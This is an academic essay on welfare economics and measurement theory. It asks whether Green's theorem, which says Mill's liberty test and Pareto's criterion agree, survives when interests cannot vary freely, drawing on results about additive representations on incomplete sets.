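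Free variation also provides states that isolate one person's interest. Lemma 11 uses two states that differ only in *j*'s interest level, so *i* cares about *j* if *i* prefers one of them. Lemma 12 shows that if *i* does care, then *i* prefers *j* to be better off. The proof starts with a state *x* that is better for *j* than a state *w*, and replaces *w* with a state that has *j*'s level from *w* and everyone else's from *x*. The new state differs from *x* only in being worse for *j*, so *i* must prefer *x* to it, given Green's further assumption that judges agree on how changes in one person's interest compare.

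The most elaborate use of free variation is in Lemma 14, which shows that two judges who agree in this sense have the same interval scale for *j*. Green divides *j*'s range into many steps that are equal on the first judge's scale. If they weren't also equal on the second judge's scale, one step would be larger than average and another smaller. For each judge, he constructs four states: *j* before and after each of these two steps, with the judge's own interest slightly lower after the step than before. Both steps exactly offset this loss for the first judge, but only the larger step is worth the loss for the second. The judges therefore disagree, which contradicts the assumption that they agree.

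As the number of steps grows, the sacrifice that balances each step shrinks. The lemma therefore requires states that take *j* across the whole range while the judge's own interest hardly changes, which is a much weaker requirement than every combination.

### When Mill's test and Pareto's agree

We can now state what these lemmas are for. Green calls a state *x* a *liberal successor* of *y* if there is a group of people such that

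- everyone in the group likes *x* at least as much as *y*, and at least one of them prefers it, and
- *x* serves the interest of everyone outside the group at least as well as *y* does.

If the group is the whole community, this is a Pareto improvement. Mill's test therefore permits every change that Pareto's does. According to Theorem 2, it permits no others under Green's assumptions.

Besides free variation, the conditions for an additive representation and agreement between judges, he needs three assumptions about preferences:

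- People are *nonpaternalistic*, which means that if everyone else likes one state at least as much as another, and it serves a person's own interest at least as well, that person likes it at least as much too.
- For each person there is a change that this person prefers and that leaves everyone else indifferent.
- There is at least one change that serves everyone's interest better and that everyone prefers.

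He also assumes that for each person, some change affects only that person's interest. This adds very little to free variation, which already lets us vary one person's interest level while holding everyone else's fixed, as long as some state serves that person's interest better than another.

If only one person is outside the group, the result follows directly from nonpaternalism. Everyone in the group goes along with the change, and it doesn't harm the outsider's interest, so the outsider goes along too. With two outsiders, nonpaternalism guarantees the support of each only if the other doesn't object, so it doesn't rule out both objecting.

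The additive representation closes this gap. From it Green derives that we can write each person's preferences as

*p*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + the sum of *d*ᵢₖ*p*ₖ over all other people *k* + a constant,

where *p* measures how much a person likes a state and *v* how well it serves their interest. The weight *d*ᵢ on a person's own interest is positive, and no weight *d*ᵢₖ on another person's preferences is negative.

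Suppose person 1 wants a change that would raise *p*₁ by 1 and leave the interests of persons 2 and 3 as they are. If 2 and 3 each give each other person's preferences a weight of ¼, then *p*₂ and *p*₃ both rise by *d*, where *d* = ¼ + ¼*d*. So *d* is ⅓, and both support the change.

Now suppose that 2 and 3 give a weight of 2 to each other's preferences. The equation becomes *d* = ¼ + 2*d*, and *d* is −¼. Each opposes the change because the other does. But then there could be no change that served everyone's interest better and that everyone preferred. It would have to raise *p*₂ by more than twice as much as *p*₃, and *p*₃ by more than twice as much as *p*₂. Since Green assumes that there is such a change, he can exclude people of this kind. (His general proof uses the geometry of convex cones.)

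Free variation helps to show that none of the weights on other people's preferences is negative. For the weight that person 2 gives to person 3, Green looks for two states that serve 2's interest equally well, where 3 prefers one of them and everyone except 2 and 3 is indifferent. Nonpaternalism then requires 2 to side with 3. To be sure that such a pair exists, Green must be able to adjust people's interests in any direction, at least by small amounts. Lemma 1 shows that he can, because each person's interest varies over some interval, and free variation combines the intervals into a box.

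Green applies the theorem to a dispute about whether governments should help people with cash or in kind, for example with public housing. Economists often object that transfers in kind are inefficient, meaning that recipients would rather have had cash of the same value. Others object that it is demeaning to help people without letting them decide how to use the help. This second objection appeals to Mill's principle. If the theorem applies, it is not separate from the first, because an efficient transfer never goes against the recipients' preferences about how to use the resources meant for them.

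### Communities in which interests are tied together

Since the theorem is about real policies, it matters whether real communities satisfy its assumptions. Green gives an example of what can happen if they don't. There are four people, and the social states are the points on a stretch of a line. Persons 1 and 3 prefer points further to the right, although points further to the left serve their interests better. Persons 2 and 4 prefer points further to the left, although points further to the right serve their interests better.

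Persons 1 and 3 support moving right, which serves the interests of 2 and 4. Persons 2 and 4 support moving left, which serves the interests of 1 and 3. Mill's test therefore permits every move in either direction, while Pareto's permits none.

Everyone in this community prefers what is worse for them, which seems to break the rule linking preferences to interests. But the rule applies only when two states differ in just one person's interest, and on the line no two states do. Nonpaternalism is equally empty. It would have some bearing on person 1 only if a move to the left, which is in 1's interest, had the support of everyone else. Person 3 always opposes such a move. (This is why the example needs two people of each type. With only persons 1 and 2, a move to the left would serve 1's interest and have 2's support, and nonpaternalism would require 1 to go along.)

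The example shows that the theorem needs some assumption about how far interests can vary independently. It doesn't show that the theorem needs full free variation, because the line violates every assumption of this type at once. No two states on the line differ in only one person's interest, no move between them leaves anyone indifferent, and no move serves everyone's interest.

The line is artificial, but interests can also be tied together because of what we mean by interest. Green allows an index of interest to include social aspects of a person's situation, and one of these might be how a person's income compares with other people's. Suppose that

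*v*ᵢ = *i*'s income − *c* × the average income,

where *c* measures how much relative income matters. If we take the average of both sides over the whole community, we find that the average interest is (1 − *c*) times the average income. As long as *c* is less than 1, we can solve for the incomes that produce any combination of interests we like. To each person's desired interest, we add *c*/(1 − *c*) times the average of all the desired interests.

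For example, suppose that there are two people and that we want both interests to be at 10. The table shows the income that each of them needs:

| *c* | Income each person needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 1 | no income is enough |

So free variation can hold even when everyone's interest depends on everyone's income, though the states it requires become more remote as *c* approaches 1.

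Free variation also requires negative incomes. Let *c* be 0.5. If *i* has no income and *j* has 4, the average is 2, so their interests are at −1 and 3. Swapping their incomes puts *j* at −1. Free variation then requires a state in which both are at −1, which is possible only if their average income is −2. So if incomes can't be negative, free variation fails for every *c* above 0, because anyone can be badly off by being poorer than others, but not everyone can be poorer than others at once. Whether this matters depends on whether we can make sense of a community in which everybody has a negative income. Perhaps we can, if they all owe money to outsiders.

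When *c* = 1, a person's interest is how far their income is above or below the average, so interests add up to zero in every state. Free variation is then logically impossible. It would allow, for example, a state in which everyone has an interest of 10, but then everyone's income would be 10 above the average.

The failure has consequences for measurement. Suppose there are three people, and person 1 could be an egoist, an altruist or spiteful. An egoist ranks states by *v*₁. An altruist ranks them by 2*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃. A spiteful person, who cares only about making the other two worse off, ranks them by −*v*₂ − *v*₃. Because *v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ is always zero, these three expressions are equal in every state. Person 1 would therefore have the same preferences in all three cases, and we cannot infer from them how much person 1 cares about the others.

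### Preferences over states that cannot exist

Green defends free variation in a footnote. He says that social states should count as conceptually possible combinations of interests, even if not all of them are technically feasible. He adds that Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky discuss the general need for a theory with a weaker assumption, and concludes that the objectionable part of his own is "a convenient technical fiction".

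It is clearly reasonable to include some states that nobody could bring about. A judge can have an opinion about a community in which everyone has a palace, even if the country doesn't have enough stone to build them. Economists routinely assume that consumers have preferences over goods they could never afford. Mongin and Pivato accept this practice where constraints affect only what is available to a person. Where constraints affect what can exist, they think that comparing the impossible alternatives "seems to be nonsensical". They say that many cases are borderline. For instance, how much use someone can get out of a durable good next year depends on how much they use it now. They think economists often overlook the difference because product sets are mathematically easier to handle.

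Decision theorists have argued about a similar assumption for decades. In Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and the agent must have preferences over every such assignment. The philosopher John Broome calls this the "Rectangular Field Assumption", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. In the entry's example, one outcome is drinking lemonade this weekend in hot weather, and there has to be an act that leads to this outcome if the weather is cold.

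Leaving the weather out of the outcome would avoid the contradiction, but Savage's theory also requires that an outcome's value not depend on the state in which it occurs. If lemonade is better on hot days, the outcome has to include the weather. So the more fully we describe outcomes, the more contradictory acts we get. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some consider these acts the main problem with Savage's result.

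Free variation raises the same tension as Savage's assumption, though it requires combinations across people rather than across states of the world. The more an interest level reflects about a person's relation to others, the more combinations are contradictory. Unlike Savage, Green can avoid the contradiction by replacing one way of serving a person's interest with another that is just as good, as with the bakery and the inn. This works unless the interest levels themselves depend on one another, as they do when only relative income matters.

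A closer parallel is in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990), which examines a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed, roughly, that if individual and social preferences obey expected utility theory, and social preferences respect unanimity, then social utility is a sum of individual utilities. To prove a version of this, Broome assumes that for any prospect and any person, there is another prospect that the person finds equally good and everyone else finds neutral. He calls this assumption "very demanding". For example, most people think a nuclear war would be terrible, so for each of them there would have to be another prospect that they find just as bad and nobody else minds.

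Free variation is more demanding in one respect, since it requires a combination for every level that the others might have, not just a neutral one. But it concerns interests, for which the example of nuclear war is less convincing. If a war would leave *i* injured and homeless, an accident could do the same to *i* alone. Such an accident can't reproduce the destruction of *i*'s family and friends, but Green could say that this matters to *i*'s preferences without affecting *i*'s interest. On a wide enough notion of interest, though, *i*'s interest includes having friends who are alive and well, so it can't be at its highest level when theirs are at the lowest. Free variation is therefore most plausible for narrow notions of interest, such as adequate housing.

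One defense of free variation is that we can add the missing states without asking anything of the judge that isn't already true. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) argues similarly that we can add options to a decision without forcing any change in the original preferences. This is correct, but it doesn't follow that the additions have no influence on the result.

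Suppose that *i* can have a mansion or a cottage and *j* can have any of the four kinds of house, except that *j* cannot have a palace while *i* has a cottage. The judge *i* is indifferent between (mansion, hovel) and (cottage, cottage), so *j*'s move from a hovel to a cottage exactly balances *i*'s loss of the mansion. Would *j* gain more by moving from a mansion to a palace?

The palace occurs only in (mansion, palace), the best of the seven possible states, so we know that a palace is better for *j* than a mansion, but not by how much. Now we add (cottage, palace). If we rank it above (mansion, mansion), *j*'s move to the palace is worth more than *i*'s sacrifice, and is therefore the larger gain. If we rank it below, the move to the palace is the smaller gain. Both rankings fit a sum and leave the judge's preferences among the seven possible states unchanged, so which gain is larger depends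 entirely on where we rank the eighth state.

Whether this is a problem depends on why the state is impossible. If it is only too expensive to bring about, *i* may still have a definite opinion about it, and our ranking reflects that opinion. If its description is contradictory, there is nothing for *i* to have an opinion about, so by ranking it we attribute to *i* a judgment about the size of *j*'s gains that *i* never made.

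Invented preferences are less of a problem for Theorem 2. Whether a change from *y* to *x* passes Mill's test or Pareto's depends only on how people rank those two states and on how well the two states serve their interests. If there is any way to add states and preferences so that all of Green's assumptions hold, the two tests also agree on the original states, even if different ways of adding them lead to different scales. For this purpose, the added states can be a fiction in the sense Green has in mind.

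However, it may be impossible to add states in which each person's interest varies separately and still satisfy the other assumptions. The community on the line is one example. The two tests disagree about its original states, so by Theorem 2 any such extension must violate at least one of those assumptions, even if we explain why person 1 wants to move right by saying that 1 cares a great deal about the interests of 2 and 4. To call free variation harmless in a particular community, one would have to show that its members' actual preferences can be extended without such a violation. Green doesn't discuss this condition.

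He relies instead on the expectation that a weaker assumption would do. But the authors he cites discuss the need for a theory with a weaker assumption, which doesn't show that one exists. Broome's account of Harsanyi's theorem shows that the expectation is sometimes right and sometimes doubtful. The economist Peter Hammond's proof assumes that the possible combinations of utilities form a product set, an assumption Broome considers "extremely strong". Yet W. M. Gorman, whose theorem Hammond uses, told Broome that a much weaker assumption would be enough to prove it. Broome's own proof depends on prospects that matter a great deal to one person and not at all to the others, and he doubts that anyone could remove the objectionable assumption.

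## The view that limited independent variation is enough

Green would have liked to assume only "some latitude for agents' interests to vary independently". Measurement theorists had long known about the problem. It appears in the title of *Conjoint measurement in utility theory with incomplete product sets* (1967), and Krantz and colleagues discussed it twice in the book that Green cites. According to Chateauneuf and Wakker's *From local to global additive representation* (1993), Krantz and colleagues stressed the importance of a theory for parts of product sets. They considered developing one by finding scales on small regions where the components do vary freely, then fitting these scales together. They expected to need "something resembling a convex region" (a region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points), and they pointed out that one would have to check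 that the pieces are consistent.

Later authors often skipped this check. Wakker writes in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II. The topological approach* (1993) that people had underestimated the difficulties. The economist Uzi Segal worked out conditions that avoid these difficulties in *Additively separable representations on non-convex sets* (1992), partly to correct a published result. Chateauneuf and Wakker generalized his theorem in a paper that appeared a year before Green's first draft, so the theory Green hoped for already existed.

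### Fitting local scales together

Let *E* be the set of all lists of interest levels that occur in some social state. Under free variation, *E* contains every list. Suppose instead that some lists are missing. A list is in the *interior* of *E* if we can change everybody's level a little, in any combination, without leaving *E*. Free variation holds in a small box around such a list, so by Debreu's theorem a sum represents the judge's ranking inside the box. The remaining question is whether the sums for different boxes can be combined into a single sum.

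Chateauneuf and Wakker show that they do if three sets are connected:

- the interior of *E*,
- each *slice* of the interior, which contains the lists that give one person a particular level, and
- each *indifference class* in the interior, which contains the lists that the judge finds exactly as good as a particular list.

They also assume that the judge's ranking is continuous and that raising one person's level always moves a list in the same direction. If the judge ignores somebody, we leave that person out of the lists. Suppose for now that *E* has no boundary points. Then if a sum represents the judge's ranking near each list, a single sum represents it on all of *E*. This sum is continuous and unique up to a common unit and a separate zero for each person, just as on a product set. Separability and double cancellation only have to hold among nearby lists.

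Segal's version covers three or more people whose levels are real numbers. For two people and regions without holes, the result goes back to a 1938 book by Wilhelm Blaschke and Gerrit Bol on the geometry of curves.

The proof starts with one box, where we fix the unit and zeros. We then take a second box that overlaps it. Both sums represent the same ranking on the overlap, so by uniqueness we can rescale the second sum to agree with the first there. Since the interior is connected, we can reach every part of it by repeating this step with more boxes.

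So far this is the method Krantz and colleagues had in mind. One possible problem is that two routes to the same interest level of *j* might give different scales for *j*. Connected slices prevent this. Suppose the two scales agree up to some level. The slice at that level contains a chain of overlapping boxes leading from one region to the other. Each box includes levels slightly above and below the given one, and neighbouring boxes agree, so the two scales must also agree a little further up and therefore never diverge.

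The sum could also fit the ranking near every list but get comparisons between distant lists wrong. It might give the same total to two lists that the judge doesn't find equally good, or different totals to two that the judge does find equally good. Within a small box, all equally good lists have the same total. If an indifference class is connected, we can move between any two of its lists through overlapping boxes without leaving the class, so all its lists have the same total.

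On a full product set, all three conditions hold automatically.

### How local scales can conflict

Chateauneuf and Wakker use two-dimensional examples to show that we can't drop the conditions on slices and indifference classes. In one example, the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ represents the ranking near every point. The sum is 0.2 at both (−1.4, 1.6) and (1.6, −1.4), but the two points don't rank equally. They lie in separate parts of the region, and the indifference class of each is disconnected.

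We can build a case like this out of interests. Suppose that *i* and *j* both start at level 0 and that the community can move along two arms. On one arm, *j* gains 2 for every 1 that *i* loses, so the community passes through (−1, 2) and (−2, 4). On the other, *i* gains 2 for every 1 that *j* loses, so it passes through (2, −1) and (4, −2). *E* contains every list in which *j*'s level is less than 0.1 away from its value on an arm at the same level of *i*.

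The judge ranks lists by the total of the two levels, except that on the arm that is good for *j*, any part of the total above 1 counts double. The judge therefore values (−2, 4) at 3 and (4, −2) at 2, and prefers (−2, 4). Within each arm, a higher total is still better, so the plain sum of the levels represents the ranking near every list. By the matching argument, it is the only sum that could represent the ranking everywhere, up to the choice of unit and zeros. But it gives both lists a total of 2, so no sum represents the whole ranking.

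Double cancellation doesn't exclude this judge. It compares six lists made from three levels for each person. On these narrow arms, all six can exist only if they are close together, and the judge's ranking of any such group agrees with the plain sum. Triple cancellation does exclude the judge, because it can relate lists on one arm to lists on the other around the total at which the double counting begins. The two rules are equivalent for a separable, continuous ranking on a connected product set, but not here, so it matters that Green assumes double cancellation, the weaker rule.

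In Chateauneuf and Wakker's examples for the other condition, the slice at which the second component is ¼ falls into two pieces. To translate this into interests again, let one arm lead from (0, 0) to (3, 3), so that both people gain, and the other from (0, 0) to (−6, 3), so that *j* gains at *i*'s expense. The judge adds the levels, except that on the first arm each unit of *j*'s level above 1 counts double. Moving *j* from 1 to 2 is then worth 2 units of *i*'s interest on the first arm but only 1 on the second, so no single scale for *j* fits both arms.

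The indifference classes are connected in this case because lists on the first arm are better than lists on the second, except for some very close to the start. But the condition on slices fails, because the lists that put *j* at level 2 are either near (2, 2) or near (−4, 2), with none in between.

The two conditions look alike because, in the geometry behind Debreu's proof, curves of equally good states play the same role as curves on which one person's level is constant. Chateauneuf and Wakker derived their examples for slices from the example for indifference classes by swapping the second component with the value of the ranking.

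### Interests that stay close together

To see how much independent variation these conditions require, suppose that *i* and *j* each have a home of between 20 and 120 square metres, and that more space always serves a person's interest better. Suppose also that in every possible state their floor areas differ by at most *e* square metres. The areas only label and order the interest levels, so equal increases in area need not be equal gains.

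If *e* is positive, *E* is a strip around the line where *i* and *j* have the same area. Its interior is in one piece, and if we fix *i*'s area, the possible areas for *j* form an interval. So the first two conditions hold.

Whether the third holds depends on the judge. Suppose a judge wishes both people well, *e* is 10, and the judge finds (50, 58) and (56, 53) equally good. In the rectangle of lists where *i* has between 50 and 56 square metres and *j* has between 53 and 58, *j* has at most 8 square metres more than *i*, and *i* has at most 3 more than *j*, so the whole rectangle lies in the strip. If *i* has 53 square metres, the list (53, 58) is better than (50, 58), and (53, 53) is worse than (56, 53). By continuity, some area for *j* between 53 and 58 makes the list as good as the original two, and there is only one such area because more space for *j* is always better. The same is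 true for every other area of *i* between 50 and 56. These lists form an unbroken curve from (50, 58) to (56, 53), so the indifference class is connected.

The argument does not depend on the particular numbers, and it extends to more than two people whose areas all stay within *e* of each other. To extend it, we compare two equally good lists and treat everyone who is better off in the first as one person and everyone who is better off in the second as another.

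The theorem therefore applies for every positive *e*. If the judge's ranking satisfies double cancellation, it determines a full interval scale for each person, with a common unit, even if their homes never differ by more than one square metre. If *e* is 0, the judge can only compare states in which both have small homes with states in which both have larger ones. Any two increasing functions *f* and *g* then represent the ranking, so the scale is only ordinal.

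In the village with the park, the possible combinations of two people's interests also form a strip, because their interests are never more than 10 apart. For a judge who wishes both people well, it doesn't matter that their interests can't vary freely.

If a judge wants *i* to do well and *j* to do badly, the judge's indifference curves run along the strip instead of across it. A curve can then leave the strip and come back, in which case its indifference class is disconnected. So whether a set of states meets the weaker conditions can depend on whose preferences we use, whereas free variation depends only on the set.

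A narrow strip also makes measurement harder in practice. On a product set, we can keep *i*'s sacrifice fixed while *j* climbs from the worst level to the best. In the strip, *i* has to climb with *j*, so we need a new sacrifice every few steps and have to compare it with the old one. Here is how we can do this when the two people may be up to two marks apart:

| Equally good lists (*i*'s mark, *j*'s mark) | Steps that must be equal |
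|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (1, 1) | *i* from 1 to 2, *j* from 0 to 1 |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | *i* from 1 to 2, *j* from 1 to 2 |
| (3, 1) and (2, 2) | *i* from 2 to 3, *j* from 1 to 2 |
| (3, 2) and (2, 3) | *i* from 2 to 3, *j* from 2 to 3 |

Each row copies the unit from the row before. Suppose *e* is 10 and the marks happen to be 5 square metres apart. There are then 20 steps between 20 and 120 square metres, and getting from *j*'s first step to the last takes 38 comparisons. If the judge makes each copy 2% too large, the last step is 2.1 times the size of the first (1.02 to the power of 38), although we would call them equal. If *e* is 50 and the marks are 25 apart, six comparisons are enough and the error is 13%. Random errors partly cancel out, but their total still tends to grow with the number of comparisons.

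This doesn't affect whether the scale exists, but it does make the difference between *e* = 0 and a very small positive *e* smaller in practice than the theorem makes it look. Someone who had to ask real people about their preferences would learn almost as little from a very thin strip as from a line.

### Sets without an interior

When *e* is 0, the theorem doesn't apply because *E* has no interior. *E* also has no interior if people care only about relative income, so that interests always add up to zero.

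Qin and Rommeswinkel (2017) give a partial result for sets of this kind in *Conditionally additive utility representations*, which studies rankings of probability distributions. Probabilities add up to 1, so one cannot change while all the others stay fixed, and ordinary separability makes no sense. Qin and Rommeswinkel instead hold the total of some of the probabilities fixed and require independence within that limit. They also assume a condition that makes trade-offs between different pairs of components comparable, and conclude that the ranking can be represented by a sum with one term for each probability.

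We can read this as a result about people who each care only about their share of a fixed total. If a judge's preferences over divisions satisfy the two conditions, a sum with one term per person represents them. But the terms don't form an interval scale, because the shares always add up to 1. If we add the same multiple of each person's share to that person's term, every total changes by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same, but the ratios between one person's gains change. Suppose each term is the square root of the share. Then a rise from 0 to 0.01 is worth 0.1, and so is a rise from 0.25 to 0.36. If we add 10 times the share to every term, the gains become 0.2 and 1.2.

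The result on probabilities follows from a more general theorem about rankings of the form *f*(*x*, *z*) + *g*(*y*, *z*), in which *x* and *y* contribute separately only once *z* is fixed. For example, *z* could be whether the village has a park. Qin and Rommeswinkel assume that the alternatives with a given *z* satisfy Chateauneuf and Wakker's conditions, which gives a sum for each *z*. Sets with different *z* have no alternatives in common, so Qin and Rommeswinkel match the sums by finding alternatives with different *z* that are equally good. Their proof for incomplete product sets covers only three components.

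### The edges of a set

Even if *E* has an interior, we may not be able to extend the scales to its boundary. Chateauneuf and Wakker require every boundary list to be a limit of interior lists, because otherwise the ranking is almost unconstrained there. In one of their examples, three components matter, but part of the set is a flat piece on which the third is always 2, so only two components vary there. The ranking satisfies separability, which normally implies double cancellation when three components matter. But double cancellation fails on the flat piece, so no sum represents the ranking.

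If boundary lists are limits of interior lists, the only remaining problem is that the numbers can be unbounded. Suppose that neither *i* nor *j* ever has more than twice as much food as the other, so neither can have nothing unless both do. A judge ranks states by the product of the two amounts. As long as both have some food, log *x*₁ + log *x*₂ represents this ranking, and it is the only sum that does, up to the choice of unit and zeros. But the logarithm falls without limit as the amounts approach zero, so no numbers assigned to having nothing would make the worst state, where both have nothing, score lower than all the others.

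Chateauneuf and Wakker's version of this example uses the same logarithms. They also found a worse case, in which the set is shaped like the Eiffel Tower. At the top of the tower, one person's scale goes to minus infinity and the other's to plus infinity. The state at the top has an ordinary place in the judge's ranking, but the sum that should represent it is undefined.

A simple test rules out such cases. For each boundary list, we check whether each person's level and the list's place in the ranking also occur in the interior. If at most one of them doesn't, we can find its number by subtraction. In the strip of homes, 120 square metres is the maximum and doesn't occur in the interior. But (120, 115) is exactly as good as some interior list, and 115 does occur there, so *f*(120) is the total for that list minus *g*(115). We can find *g*(120) in the same way, and then add the two to get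 the total for (120, 120). The strip therefore has no problem at its edges. The food example fails the test because zero for *i*, zero for *j* and the worst place in the ranking occur only together.

Chateauneuf and Wakker's proof relies on connectedness throughout. They had neither a proof nor a counterexample for a version that assumes solvability and the Archimedean condition instead. *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (2016) uses an Archimedean condition on sets of a special shape, which it covers with rectangles. This gap does not affect Green, because he assumes connectedness.

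### Social prospects and network games

Mongin and Pivato have already used the theorem in welfare theory. They rank social prospects, which specify how well each person would do in each contingency, such as a good or a bad harvest. With three people and two contingencies, a prospect has six components. They don't want to assume that all combinations of these components exist, because one person's benefits can depend on what others earn, and crops depend on the weather.

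They assume that each person ranks the possibilities for their own row of the table, and that the social ranking follows that person's ranking when all other rows are the same. Likewise, each contingency has a ranking of outcomes, which the social ranking follows when the outcomes in all other contingencies are the same. Together with continuity and the assumption that higher numbers are better, this implies that, near every prospect, the social ranking can be represented by a sum. If the set of prospects satisfies the three connectedness conditions, a single sum represents the ranking on the whole set.

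Their main theorem also assumes that the ranking of outcomes is the same in every contingency and that the same outcomes are possible in each. It follows that everybody maximizes expected utility using the same probabilities, and that society maximizes the sum of their expected utilities. This is a version of Harsanyi's theorem that doesn't start from expected utility. So a strong and controversial conclusion about welfare follows without a product set, though one may take that conclusion as a reason to reject one of the premises.

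Mongin and Pivato also describe a type of set on which indifference classes are connected. The set is convex, all components are at least zero, and if it contains a list, it contains every list with lower levels. The ranking must be quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two lists is never worse than both of them. Suppose two people's incomes can add up to at most 10. Free variation fails because they can't both have 10. The straight line between two equally good divisions lies in the set, and no point on it is worse than these divisions. If we reduce both incomes in proportion at each point until the division is exactly as good as the first two, we stay in the set and get an unbroken curve between them.

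This is useful for Green, who had to include states that aren't feasible. For a judge who favours mixtures in this way, the combinations that limited resources permit can be enough. We then don't have to ask what the judge thinks of a country where everyone has a palace.

The same method appears in game theory. Root and Sadler (2026), in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, consider a player whose utility depends on their own action and those of several opponents. They want to write this utility as a sum with one term per opponent, where each term may also depend on the player's own action. When the player's action is fixed, the opponents' actions form a product set, so the classical theorem provides a sum. They then have to match the sums for different actions of the player.

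This is easiest if there is a reference action that the opponents can make exactly as good as any given state. Root and Sadler note that it is also enough to cover the set of states with overlapping open regions that each have such an action, and to rescale the utilities so that they match on the overlaps. They don't check for the conflicts that Chateauneuf and Wakker describe. None can arise in Root and Sadler's example, because the regions are nested, with the player's action between 1/*N* and *N* for larger and larger *N*.

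They also give an example in which no sum exists. The player prefers every action of at least π/2 to every smaller action, whatever the opponents do. For a fixed action, the player prefers a larger total *T* of the opponents' actions, and *T* has no upper limit. If the player chooses 1, a sum with one term per opponent must have the form *a* + *bT*, with *b* positive. For large enough *T*, this exceeds the value of any given state in which the player chooses π/2, even though the player prefers that state.

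(As Root and Sadler define it, the player's ranking jumps at π/2, which violates their own assumption of continuity. This is easy to repair. Let the player be indifferent between all states with the action π/2, and rank states with a larger action *s* by (*s* − π/2)*T*. The difficulty with the action 1 remains.)

This problem is similar to the one in the food example. The utilities of states on one side of the threshold already use up all the numbers, so none are left for states on the other side. This cannot happen if the regions overlap, because states near the threshold then belong to a region that extends across it.

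### Repairing Green's proof

What happens to Green's lemmas if, instead of free variation, we assume that *E* satisfies Chateauneuf and Wakker's conditions for each judge, including the test for boundary lists?

| What free variation provides | What limited variation provides |
|---|---|
| A box in which all interests vary (Lemma 1) | The same, since *E* has an interior |
| Complete interest relations (Lemma 6) | Nothing, so we have to assume completeness |
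| A sum for each judge (Lemma 10) | The same, by Chateauneuf and Wakker's theorem, if the judge's ranking of lists is continuous |
| States that isolate one person's interest (Lemmas 11 and 12) | Such states for small changes, which are enough |
| Judges who agree have the same scale for *j* (Lemma 14) | The same, with a change to the proof |

Green's proof of Lemma 14 divides *j*'s range into steps that are equal for one judge and picks two that are unequal for another. These two steps may be at opposite ends of *j*'s range. In a narrow strip, the judge then has no interest level that is possible alongside both, so the states in Green's argument don't exist. But if the steps are not all equal for the second judge, two neighbouring steps must be unequal. We can make the steps small enough that both of these fit into one small box, and run Green's argument on them.

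The order of the proof also has to change. In the strip, we could show that indifference classes are connected only for a judge who wishes both people well. Green derives this goodwill in Lemma 12, after he has established the sum, but that part of the lemma needs only two states that differ in one person's interest and the assumption that judges agree. We can therefore prove goodwill first for small improvements, extend the result to larger ones step by step, and then use it to establish the sum.

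Green treats the lists as a product set in arguing that the judge's ranking of them is continuous. On a smaller set, one would have to adapt this argument or assume continuity.

Once every judge has a sum and the judges agree on the scales, the rest of the proof uses free variation only to adjust people's interests by small amounts, which the interior of *E* allows. The final step is about weights and doesn't involve the set of states. So Theorem 2 still holds. Under Green's other assumptions, Mill's test and Pareto's agree about all changes, including large ones. For example, they agree in a community where nobody's home is ever more than ten square metres larger than anyone else's.

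The theorem still doesn't cover communities in which interests can't vary independently at all. In Green's example of four people on a line, *E* has no interior, and the two tests disagree.

The repair's main drawback is that it assumes interest relations are complete. Without free variation, it may be impossible to change *j*'s interest level from the monk's to the surgeon's while leaving everyone else's as it is, so Green can no longer derive completeness from *j*'s preferences. Intermediate lives don't help, because each life might be comparable with the next in terms of *j*'s interest without the first being comparable with the last. For example, a teacher's life could be better for *j* than either the monk's or the surgeon's, even if those two are incomparable. Someone who thinks that some lives are incomparable could therefore reject the completeness assumption while accepting everything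 else in the repaired proof.

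## The view that finitely many comparisons set only bounds

We can start from whatever comparisons a judge makes and look for numbers that fit them, without assuming that interests vary freely, or even a little. The judge may rank five states or five hundred, and may leave some pairs unranked, so someone who thinks that the monk's life and the surgeon's are incomparable can also use this method. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that incomplete sets are hard to handle in the continuous theory, but say that such sets raise "no difficulty" here. However, the method usually gives ranges rather than exact numbers.

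### A system with eight states

Suppose that *i* can have a hovel, a cottage or a mansion, that *j* can also have a palace, and that only eight combinations exist. The judge *i* ranks them as follows, with 8 for the best:

| | *j*: hovel | *j*: cottage | *j*: mansion | *j*: palace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *i*: mansion | 2 | 6 | 8 | – |
| *i*: cottage | – | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| *i*: hovel | – | 1 | – | 5 |

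If this ranking comes from a sum, there are five gains to find. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be *j*'s gains from hovel to cottage, cottage to mansion, and mansion to palace. Let *s* be *i*'s gain from hovel to cottage, and let *i*'s gain from cottage to mansion be the unit.

Each pair of adjacent states in the ranking gives an inequality. For example, in the move from (cottage, palace) to (mansion, mansion), *i* gains 1 and *j* loses *r*. The judge prefers the second state, so *r* is less than 1.

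| Better state | Worse state | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| (mansion, mansion) | (cottage, palace) | *r* < 1 |
| (cottage, palace) | (mansion, cottage) | *q* + *r* > 1 |
| (mansion, cottage) | (hovel, palace) | *q* + *r* < 1 + *s* |
| (hovel, palace) | (cottage, mansion) | *r* > *s* |
| (cottage, mansion) | (cottage, cottage) | *q* > 0 |
| (cottage, cottage) | (mansion, hovel) | *p* > 1 |
| (mansion, hovel) | (hovel, cottage) | *p* < 1 + *s* |

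States further apart in the ranking add nothing new, because we get their inequalities by adding up these seven.

Since *s* < *r* < 1, the last two rows imply that *p* lies between 1 and 2. The other three gaps all lie between 0 and 1. These ranges are as narrow as the comparisons allow, and every value within them occurs in some solution, because the average of two solutions is also a solution.

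Every solution has *p* > *r*, so *j* gains more by moving from a hovel to a cottage than from a mansion to a palace. This does not follow from the ranking of houses alone. But we know very little about how much more *j* gains, because the ratio of the first gain to the second has no upper limit. In one solution, *p* = 1.1, *q* = 0.5, *r* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.8, and the first gain is about 1.2 times the second. In another, *p* = 1.05, *q* = 0.95, *r* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.09, and the first gain is 10.5 times the second.

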